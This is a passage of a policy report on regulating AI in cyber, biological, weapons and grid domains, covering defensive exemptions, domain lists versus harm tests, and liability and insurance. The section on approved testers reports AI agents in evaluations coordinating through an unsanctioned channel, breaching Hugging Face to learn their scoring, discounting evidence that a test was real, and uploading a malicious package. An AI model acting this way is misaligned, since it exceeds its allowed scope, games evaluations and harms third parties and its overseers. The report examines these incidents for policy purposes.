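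This estimate is rough. Maintainers probably fix the most dangerous flaws first, some reports don't need a patch, and AI may speed up the repairs. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and operators of power and water systems often can't install one quickly.

### Patches, attackers and outages

Once a patch is released, users also have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, before the current models existed.

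Such a race took place in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

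The episode mostly supports the exemption. The flaws were already there, and if criminals had found them first, there might have been no warning. But the leak gave defenders less time. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A volunteer with a hundred reports may not fix them all within 90 days, and publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

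Hurried patching can also do damage. Several large organisations had technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the one at the National Security Agency to patching, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its own. The NSA's failure is a documented example of the harm rushing can do, and a reason to try a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere. But testing also gives attackers who study the patch more time to act.

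### Approved testers, disobedient models

Vetting users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

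Testers had told the Claude models in the four break-ins that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

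The people running these tests worked for or with the developers and would have passed almost any background check. Exempt work therefore needs technical limits as well, such as a gateway that lets a testing program reach only the client's computers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce the risk, but the gateway would still work if the training failed. In August OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for individuals but only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. After the July break-in, OpenAI should have made both compulsory.

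### Two older exemptions

The main rule of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention includes a defensive exemption. States may develop or keep biological agents and toxins only of types and in quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but would struggle to justify keeping a tonne.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspectors. Honest governments can also disagree about what its exemption for defensive work covers. Around 2000, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a live agent, to understand the threat. Lawyers and arms-control experts disputed whether this counted as defence. An exemption that depends on purpose needs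 someone outside the programme to check the work. An inspector can at least measure the amount of anthrax. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the number of users, the systems they may test and the requests they make.

An export control on intrusion software failed in the opposite way, by restricting defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools and technology for software that secretly takes over computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But the wording also covered much of what researchers send each other when they report flaws across borders. When the US government proposed its own version in 2015, researchers and companies objected strongly. That year HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulties.

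In 2017 the members amended the control to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule followed in 2021 and added a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission. These changes were sensible because they exempt particular activities and withdraw the exemption where there are signs of abuse. But the American rule came eight years after the original agreement. Legislators drafting an AI ban should write the exemption first, because defenders now have a head start of only months.

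### Can defence keep up?

Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would halt the most advanced AI, accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical software. But they expect a period in which AI can already attack systems that nobody has yet secured. They also think some technologies will permanently favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons.

The 2026 evidence supports the first claim. Thousands of reported flaws have no known patch, and downloadable models are some months from being able to find many of them. But so far the PHP flaws haven't led to the mass attacks people feared, and defenders got the strongest models first. If AI also becomes able to test and install patches safely, the dangerous period could be short. The key measure is the backlog of serious flaws in software that people use. If it shrinks before downloadable models catch up, early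 access for defenders is working.

The argument is stronger for biology. A company can send a patch to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine reaches people far more slowly, and some people won't take it. Better ventilation, protective equipment and detection would help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has seen, but governments have to pay for them in advance.

None of this is a reason to deny defenders the models that already exist. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using them, and its restrictions on new training might lengthen the defenders' head start, because downloadable models would catch up more slowly. Their argument is stronger against relying on the exemption alone, particularly if each new generation of models produces another backlog before maintainers have cleared the last one.

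### Conditions for an exemption

A legislator who restricts cyber and biological AI could exempt defensive work on these conditions:

- The approval names the work and the targets. A penetration tester may attack only systems whose owners have agreed in writing, and a gateway blocks everything else. A vaccine researcher gets access for a particular project in a laboratory that already has permission to handle the pathogen.
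- Someone other than the developer sets the standard for vetting and tests it, for example by sending in applicants with forged credentials. Rejected defenders, including foreign ones, can appeal.
- Users get the least dangerous output that does the job. A small company that only needs patches doesn't get a model that writes attacks.
- The model stays on computers where the provider or a secure facility can keep records, notice misuse and cut off access. The provider protects the weights of any model trained to refuse less.
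- Users report the flaws they find in other people's software privately, with a tested patch where possible. Providers who find flaws by the thousand help to pay for the repairs.
- A regulator reviews the restriction whenever downloadable models catch up. At that point the paperwork may slow honest defenders without stopping any attackers.

Under the last condition, most of the restriction on cyber tools could end within a year or two. The condition should be much harder to meet for pathogen design, because attackers' ability to download one dangerous model is a poor reason to release a better one.

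## Should dangerous domains be listed by name or caught by a general test of harm?

Legislators should name the dangerous uses they know about, and give a regulator a general test of harm for the ones they don't. Developers can see in advance what a list covers, but the list goes out of date. A general test can cover a danger nobody foresaw, but two officials may apply it to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

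Traffic law often uses both specific rules and a general test. A driver can check a speedometer against a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and a court needs little more than a camera reading. Someone who drives at 45 through a crowd has kept to the limit, so many countries also have an offence of dangerous driving, which leaves more for the court to decide.

A list for AI might include "systems that design pathogens", and to enforce it a regulator has to show what the system does. A general test might cover any system with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people. The regulator would then have to show the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

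Experts can agree fairly easily on which domains to name. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a December 2025 meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed unacceptable AI risks. Their seven domains included autonomous weapons, offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They found it harder to agree on the rules within each domain.

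### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a "general-purpose criterion" that bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it exempts types and quantities that fit peaceful purposes. Three lists, called schedules, also name particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. The strictest covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin.

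Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, reportedly in part to stay outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments were then negotiating. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add several groups of Novichoks to its strictest list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The treaty's inspectors found that it resembled the newly listed agents but wasn't on the list.

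Using it was still illegal under the general ban. The ban also covers chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on civilians. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses it in huge amounts. The general ban prevented none of these attacks, but no government could argue that a new molecule was permitted.

The same ban would cover a new nerve agent that an AI model designed, once someone made it as a weapon. The ban doesn't restrict the model, because it depends on how people intend to use the chemical.

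### Pathogens and exports

American laboratories need government approval to hold the pathogens and toxins on an official list of "select agents", and their staff must pass security checks. Officials review the list at least every two years but can still be slow to add to it. The SARS virus spread around the world in 2003, and officials added it to the list in 2012.

A list of organisms also doesn't cover everything researchers might do to them. In 2011, two teams reported making versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy that combined 15 agents and toxins with seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. In 2014 it moved further towards a general test by pausing funding for work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

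The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them resume. Some of the work involved mice that scientists needed to test MERS treatments. A 2024 policy combined a longer list with a test for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. President Trump ordered agencies to replace that policy the day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, and he paused federal funding for research that met another general definition of danger. Laboratories that plan experiments years ahead have had trouble knowing which rule will apply.

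Lists can burden research too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2010 that after the United States tightened its rules on listed agents, each paper on anthrax or Ebola cost roughly two to five times as much as before. The number of papers still grew because the government spent much more on the subject.

Export law adds a "catch-all" to its lists. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or the government tells it, that the buyer will use the item for certain purposes, such as making chemical weapons. The government can give this notice by letter, which can take effect immediately but binds only the company that receives it. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The general rule followed about six weeks later.

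For AI models, the catch-all may matter more than the lists. The Centre for Future Generations found that the main multilateral control lists didn't mention advanced AI. Several covered software for developing weapons, which might indirectly include a model, but gave no specifications that an exporter could check. The catch-all also has a gap, because a developer who releases a model for public download may never know who uses it.

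### What the European Union can add to its list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the European Commission can add a use without new legislation if it falls within one of these areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, and whether other law already deals with the risk.

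These criteria are sensible, and a virus-design model might raise concern under several of them. But biology isn't one of the eight areas, so the Commission couldn't add the model however dangerous it was. The same would be true of most hacking tools. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can add an area, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

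The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), proposed no change to Annex III. One member state had suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission said existing law on cyberattacks seemed sufficient, but flagged the idea for monitoring. It also flagged for monitoring a proposal to extend Annex III's infrastructure entry from safety components to other systems that keep infrastructure running.

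The review also tested the list against 3,791 reported incidents and hazards from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission examined about 30 per cent of them in detail, and roughly a third of those, or about 380, probably fell within the eight areas. Many matched a listed use, but a "considerable number" didn't clearly match any, particularly those involving political disinformation. The list was therefore missing some uses before the main duties attached to it had begun to apply.

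The Commission had a fair reason to wait, since neither it nor national authorities had any experience of enforcing those duties. But most of its evidence came from media reports of incidents, the newest of which was a year old when the review appeared. Such evidence is useful for harms that happen often, such as unfair decisions about benefits, but less useful for pathogen design, where the first incident might be an epidemic.

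Even a named use can be hard to interpret. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026. The Commission published only a draft that May. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation.

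The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component but did not settle whether a grid controller is one. The regulation's preamble says that a system intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function, which gives the controller's manufacturer another argument that the duties do not apply.

### Naming the output and testing the system

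The same regulation shows that legislators can add to a list fairly quickly when they want to. It bans certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026.

The new ban combines a list with a general test, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The law names the forbidden material. A company may not sell a system if making that material is

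- the system's intended purpose; or
- a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

A legislator could write the biology rule in the same way. It would name the output, such as a design that makes a human virus more transmissible, and cover any tool that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards. But the wording on modification would need to change to cover downloaded models that users can retrain.

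### Deaths, dollars and three routes to disaster

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a threshold of harm with a list of ways to cause it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

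- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The three routes make the definition easier to apply, but they exclude most accidents. Suppose an AI system misjudges a storm and causes a regional blackout that kills 200 people. The incident doesn't count, because the system hasn't helped anyone make a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped control. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most military use.

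The law applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so it excludes narrow systems however much computation they use. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different test, with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which is much harder to show than a foreseeable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that its duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for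 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The thresholds are political choices. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the state's bill that set the figure at more than 100 people, and legislators later halved it. A round number is still useful because it lets a developer and a regulator agree on what they are trying to predict.

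Both laws mainly use the definition to decide what large developers must plan for and report. A developer that estimates a risk badly may publish a poor plan, but it can still release its model. In a domain carve-out, the same definition could decide whether a system needs a licence, so developers would have much more reason to dispute it. A federal law might also restrict which models can be released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

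### General tests in court

A US sentencing law shows how a general test of harm can fail. The law gave longer sentences for illegal gun possession to people with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges disagreed for years about which crimes this last clause covered. After deciding four cases on the clause, the Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutionally vague in *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

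A central problem was that judges had to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and guess how risky it was. The court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. This suggests that a harm test for AI should apply to the tested performance of a particular system. A test that asked how dangerous biological AI usually is would be much easier to challenge.

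Britain tried a general test because manufacturers kept making small changes to drugs on its banned list and selling the results legally. A 2016 law banned the supply of almost any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, medicines and a few others. The next year, two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because doctors also use it as an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal later held that canisters sold for parties weren't medicine, and in 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the list of controlled drugs by name. The general test let the police act against new drugs at once, but settling the status of nitrous oxide took a court ruling and then a listing.

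### Six systems under a simple list and a simple test

Suppose a list covers AI that

- selects and attacks targets;
- writes working attacks on computer systems;
- designs pathogens on the American select-agent list; or
- controls a power grid.

Suppose the alternative to a list of named domains is a harm test that covers any system with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The table applies both rules to the six systems from the start of this report. A false alarm is a system that gets stricter treatment without needing it, and a miss is a system that needs it but doesn't get it. The harm test results are rough judgements because nobody has measured these probabilities.

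| System | Simple list | Simple harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Correctly left to vehicle law | False alarm if a faulty update to a whole fleet counts as one incident |
| Weapon that picks its own targets | Covered. False alarm: a ship's gun that fires only at missiles | Miss: a small drone that kills a few people in each attack |
| Virus-design model | Covered for listed pathogens. Miss: a model that designs a new virus | Covered or missed, depending on whose estimate the regulator accepts |
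| Vulnerability finder | Covered if it writes attacks. Miss: one that finds flaws and leaves the attack to its user | Covered if it works on widely used software. False alarm: a defender's tool under strict access controls |
| Grid controller | Covered. False alarm: a controller for one village | Covered if it runs a region; the village controller is correctly left out |
| Trading bot | Correctly left to trading rules | False alarm: a large bot that could lose $1 billion but already has working limits |

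The harm test misses the drone because it counts only the deaths in a single incident. If 1,000 drones each wrongly kill one civilian in separate attacks, 1,000 people die but no incident passes the threshold. A legislator could fix this by adding up the harm from all copies of a system over a year, but the test would then also cover every large fleet of self-driving cars because of ordinary road deaths.

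The virus-design model is the hardest case for the harm test. One expert might put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and no safe experiment could show who was right. Small risks also add up. If 1,000 similar models each had a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of contributing to a separate epidemic, each would pass the test, but the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 5 per cent a year.

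Using the two rules together would remove many of the errors. A listed system would get stricter treatment unless its developer showed that the risk was negligible, an exception that would cover the village controller and the ship's gun. To treat an unlisted system as strictly, the regulator would have to show that the system met the harm test and that no other regulator already controlled the risk. The car and the trading bot would stay under their current regulators, while a program that switched thousands of home batteries on and off could come under the rules for grids. For biology, where the estimates are least reliable, regulators should rely mainly on the list, which should name dangerous changes to viruses as well as known pathogens.

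### Who should be able to change the list?

An expert regulator should be able to add a use or a whole domain to the list within weeks, but only temporarily. Under American drug law, for example, the government can put a new drug on the controlled list with 30 days' notice if it poses an imminent hazard. The listing expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless officials complete the full procedure. An AI regulator with this power could act on a dangerous new capability while it gathered evidence, and the legislature could cancel the listing at any time.

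This would give officials more power than the EU gives the Commission. The case for the EU's caution is that elected legislators should decide which parts of the economy face heavy duties. But the Parliament and the Council already have at least three months to veto a use the Commission adds to Annex III, and they could have the same veto over a new area.

California has left less room for change than New York, which gives its financial regulator broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, and only the legislature can act on the advice.

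International lists are harder to change because they often need everyone's agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, works by consensus and includes Russia. Since 2022, some other members have adopted new controls on their own because the group couldn't agree on them. If a treaty on AI includes a list, a large majority of its members should be able to change it.

Companies will lobby over any list that costs them money. Of the 409 organisations that answered the EU's consultation for the Annex III review, 150 were companies, 93 were associations, 56 were civil-society groups, and 24 were universities, research institutes or think tanks. The Commission also counted respondents who skipped the question about the list as satisfied with it, which made support for the list look stronger. Participants in The Future Society's meeting worried that companies would threaten to withdraw their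 services, and that demands for measurable proof could delay action on some harms indefinitely.

A regulator needs companies' technical knowledge, so it shouldn't shut them out. A panel of scientists with no financial stake could publicly recommend changes to the list, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons within a fixed time if it refused. Removing a use should be harder than adding one temporarily. Before the Commission can remove a system from the list, Article 7 of the EU AI Act already requires it to show that the system no longer poses significant risks and that removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection. Some companies may lobby to have a competitor's product listed, which is another reason for temporary listings to expire.

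In biology, a list that described exactly which changes make a virus more dangerous would help the people it was meant to stop. The regulator could instead publish only the general category, test developers' models confidentially, and give them a binding answer before release.

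## Would liability alone be enough in high-consequence domains?

Liability alone is enough only where victims can trace the harm to a developer who can pay for it. Some cyber tools and small grid controllers meet both conditions, but few weapons and almost no virus-design models do.

The mildest carve-out would only withdraw Aguirre's safe harbor, so developers of narrow systems in dangerous domains would be strictly liable but would not need approval before release. But Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks from a new technology, and that regulators will have to prevent them.

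### Care and deployment

Unlike strict liability, fault-based liability makes a company pay for an accident only if it took less than reasonable care. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A company can still be liable if it takes the same precautions as its competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, although few tugs had one.

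Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares the two rules with a simple example. The table applies his numbers (Shavell 2002, in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*) to a company that sells AI grid controllers. An accident does $100 million of damage, and the figures are for each utility the company supplies.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
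|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15 million | $15 million |
| Moderate | $3 million | 10% | $10 million | $13 million |
| High | $6 million | 8% | $8 million | $14 million |

Moderate care is best, because high care costs another $3 million and prevents only $2 million of expected harm. A strictly liable company pays for both its care and any harm it causes, so it chooses moderate care. Under fault-based liability, a court that applied Hand's formula would also expect moderate care. The company would again choose it, because it would spend $3 million and owe nothing else, whereas with no care it would expect to pay $15 million.

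Fault-based and strict liability differ in how many controllers the company sells. Suppose five utilities would bring it $20 million, $16 million, $10 million, $5 million and $2 million before the costs of safety and accidents. Under fault-based liability, each sale costs it $3 million in care, so it supplies four. Under strict liability, it also pays for $10 million in expected harm per sale, so each costs $13 million and it supplies two. The third and fourth sales earn $15 million but cost $26 million, including $20 million in expected harm to other people. Shavell (2005) proves in *Liability for Accidents* that, under fault-based liability, careful companies do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay for the harm that remains. The problem grows with that harm, which is a good reason to restore strict liability in dangerous domains.

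The main objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay all the costs of its activity when it receives only some of the benefits. If the third utility's customers gained $8 million beyond what the company earned, the sale would be worth $18 million and cost $13 million, but the company would turn it down because it would earn only $10 million. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection mainly about general-purpose models, whose developers can't foresee or easily insure against every misuse. The objection is weaker for narrow models because they have fewer possible uses. Strict liability may therefore suit narrow systems in dangerous domains better than chatbots.

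### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

The grid example assumes that the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. The utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on safety.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns are derived from these figures.

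| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The developer, however, can lose at most $5 billion, so the basic programme is its cheapest option.

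Ramakrishnan argues that fault-based liability works better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. This holds if courts require the advanced programme, since the developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But by Hand's formula, courts should require the comprehensive programme. The developer would then save money by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy, so neither rule produces the right level of safety.

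Economists disagree about whether strict or fault-based liability produces more care when a company can't pay damages in full. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability does if precautions cost money, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that fault-based liability may produce less care. One reason is that when a company is about to go bankrupt, the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to victims, so the precautions cost its owners less than they seem to.

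A university team that puts a virus-design model online is an extreme case of a developer that couldn't pay for the harm it caused, because an epidemic could cost trillions of dollars. A large company could deliberately create the same problem by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators can respond by making parent companies liable and punishing executives, as Aguirre would for gross negligence, but neither measure would raise enough money to cover the cost of an epidemic.

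### Dynamite and tigers

Without a new statute, victims would have to persuade a court that developing the system was an "abnormally dangerous activity", to which American law applies strict liability. The traditional test, from a summary of the law called the Restatement (Second) of Torts, asks

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how great the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
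- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens; and
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The newer Restatement (Third) requires a highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it excludes activities in common use. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category. A virus-design model might qualify because the possible harm is so large, but its developer could reply that checking users removes much of the risk. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to get harder to make as dangerous capabilities become common. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. A construction company that blasts rock is strictly liable, but the dynamite's manufacturer usually isn't, and a developer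 who sells a model looks more like the manufacturer.

Aguirre's own precedent is the transport of explosives, petrol, poisons, infectious agents and radioactive waste, where the strictness depends on the cargo. A truck that carries only dynamite on one short road isn't treated more leniently because it is specialised, and its driver's intelligence doesn't matter. By this precedent, a narrow model should lose the safe harbor if it can help someone make something as dangerous as the infectious agents on Aguirre's list.

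American courts haven't applied strict liability to every hazardous cargo, though. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to apply it after a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical. Judge Richard Posner wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, and that ordinary care could have prevented the leak. A statute for AI would therefore have to name the activity, such as releasing a pathogen-design model for anyone to download.

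Wild animals, which Aguirre mentions in a footnote, are a better precedent for his three properties. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable because the tiger acts on its own and nobody can reliably train the danger out of it. A legislator could use both precedents to impose strict liability for systems that nobody can control and for narrow systems that produce something very dangerous.

### Soldiers and weapon makers

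Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by federal employees, but not claims that arise from combat in wartime or from injuries abroad. In a 1972 case about a sonic boom from military aircraft, the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't allow any strict liability claims. Restoring strict liability for autonomous weapons would therefore give victims no claim against the army unless Congress also changed the act.

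Manufacturers have a separate defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter copilot argued that he drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a bad design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. A maker of targeting software might struggle to use this defence, because nobody can specify in advance how a neural network will classify every object.

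Claims against a weapon's maker may fail if they arise from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iranian families later received compensation through a settlement between the two governments.

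### Hackers, outbreaks and blackouts

When a criminal uses a developer's program in a cyberattack, a court may decide that the crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim's loss, especially if the developer couldn't have foreseen it. This defence is weak for a program that writes attacks, since someone was likely to use it for one. But the victim still has to find out which program the attacker used, and negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses.

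A statute could remove some of these obstacles. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. But if developers had to pay for every crime committed with their models, they might stop offering tools that help far more defenders than attackers. A better rule would hold developers strictly liable if they let anyone download an attack-writing model, and liable only when at fault if they vet users and keep the model on their own servers.

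Victims of an epidemic would have a harder time suing, because investigators may never establish where the pathogen came from. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI took almost seven years to name an army scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the culprit, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of scientists concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The government later paid $2.5 million to a victim's widow, who argued that the army had guarded its anthrax poorly.

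A person infected with an AI-designed virus would have to show that someone designed it, that they used a particular model, and that the model made a difference. A model on a private laptop might leave no record. If investigators narrowed the source to five equally likely models, each developer would have a 20 per cent chance of being responsible, well short of the usual "more likely than not" standard. In 1980 California's highest court let victims in a similar position recover damages from several makers of a harmful drug according to their market shares. Legislators could extend this approach to AI, but victims would still need evidence that the virus came from an AI model.

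For blackouts, the obstacle to liability is often a legal limit on what utilities owe. Many state regulators let utilities exclude liability for ordinary negligence to keep electricity cheap. After New York's 1977 blackout, courts found that Con Edison had been grossly negligent. Yet Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant who fell on dark basement stairs, recovered nothing from the company because his landlord bought the electricity for that part of the building. The state's highest court wanted to keep Con Edison's liability manageable. In Texas, a court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has immunity as an arm of the state.

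These limits don't necessarily protect an AI developer that supplies a utility. Strict liability could therefore let blackout victims sue the developer, unless the supply contract requires the utility to reimburse the developer.

California holds utilities strictly liable for property damage from fires that their equipment starts, so they must pay even if they took reasonable care. The utility PG&E still neglected an old transmission line, which started a fire that killed 85 people in November 2018. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later with an estimated $30 billion in fire liabilities, and paid victims partly in its own shares. The threat of liability hadn't prevented the fire, so California then created a $21 billion fund for future fires and added checks in advance by giving better protection to utilities with a state safety certificate.

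### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

If a law requires developers to buy insurance, they pay for the risk of a disaster in advance, through the premium. In Ramakrishnan's example, full cover would cost the developer at least $2 billion with the basic safety programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so spending another $190 million on safety would save $1.8 billion in premiums.

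Compulsory liability insurance encourages care only if insurers can check the developer's precautions. If they can't, Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, it may reduce care because the company no longer risks its own money. He finds that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may then be better. But this requirement also excludes small companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst case.

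An insurer could test a grid controller in simulation and charge more if it fails. The insurer would have trouble pricing coverage for a virus-design model, because there is no record of past disasters. Insurers also avoid covering losses that hit many customers at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude some of the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies.

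The American nuclear industry addresses this by pooling its risk under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Operators have a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for another's mistake.

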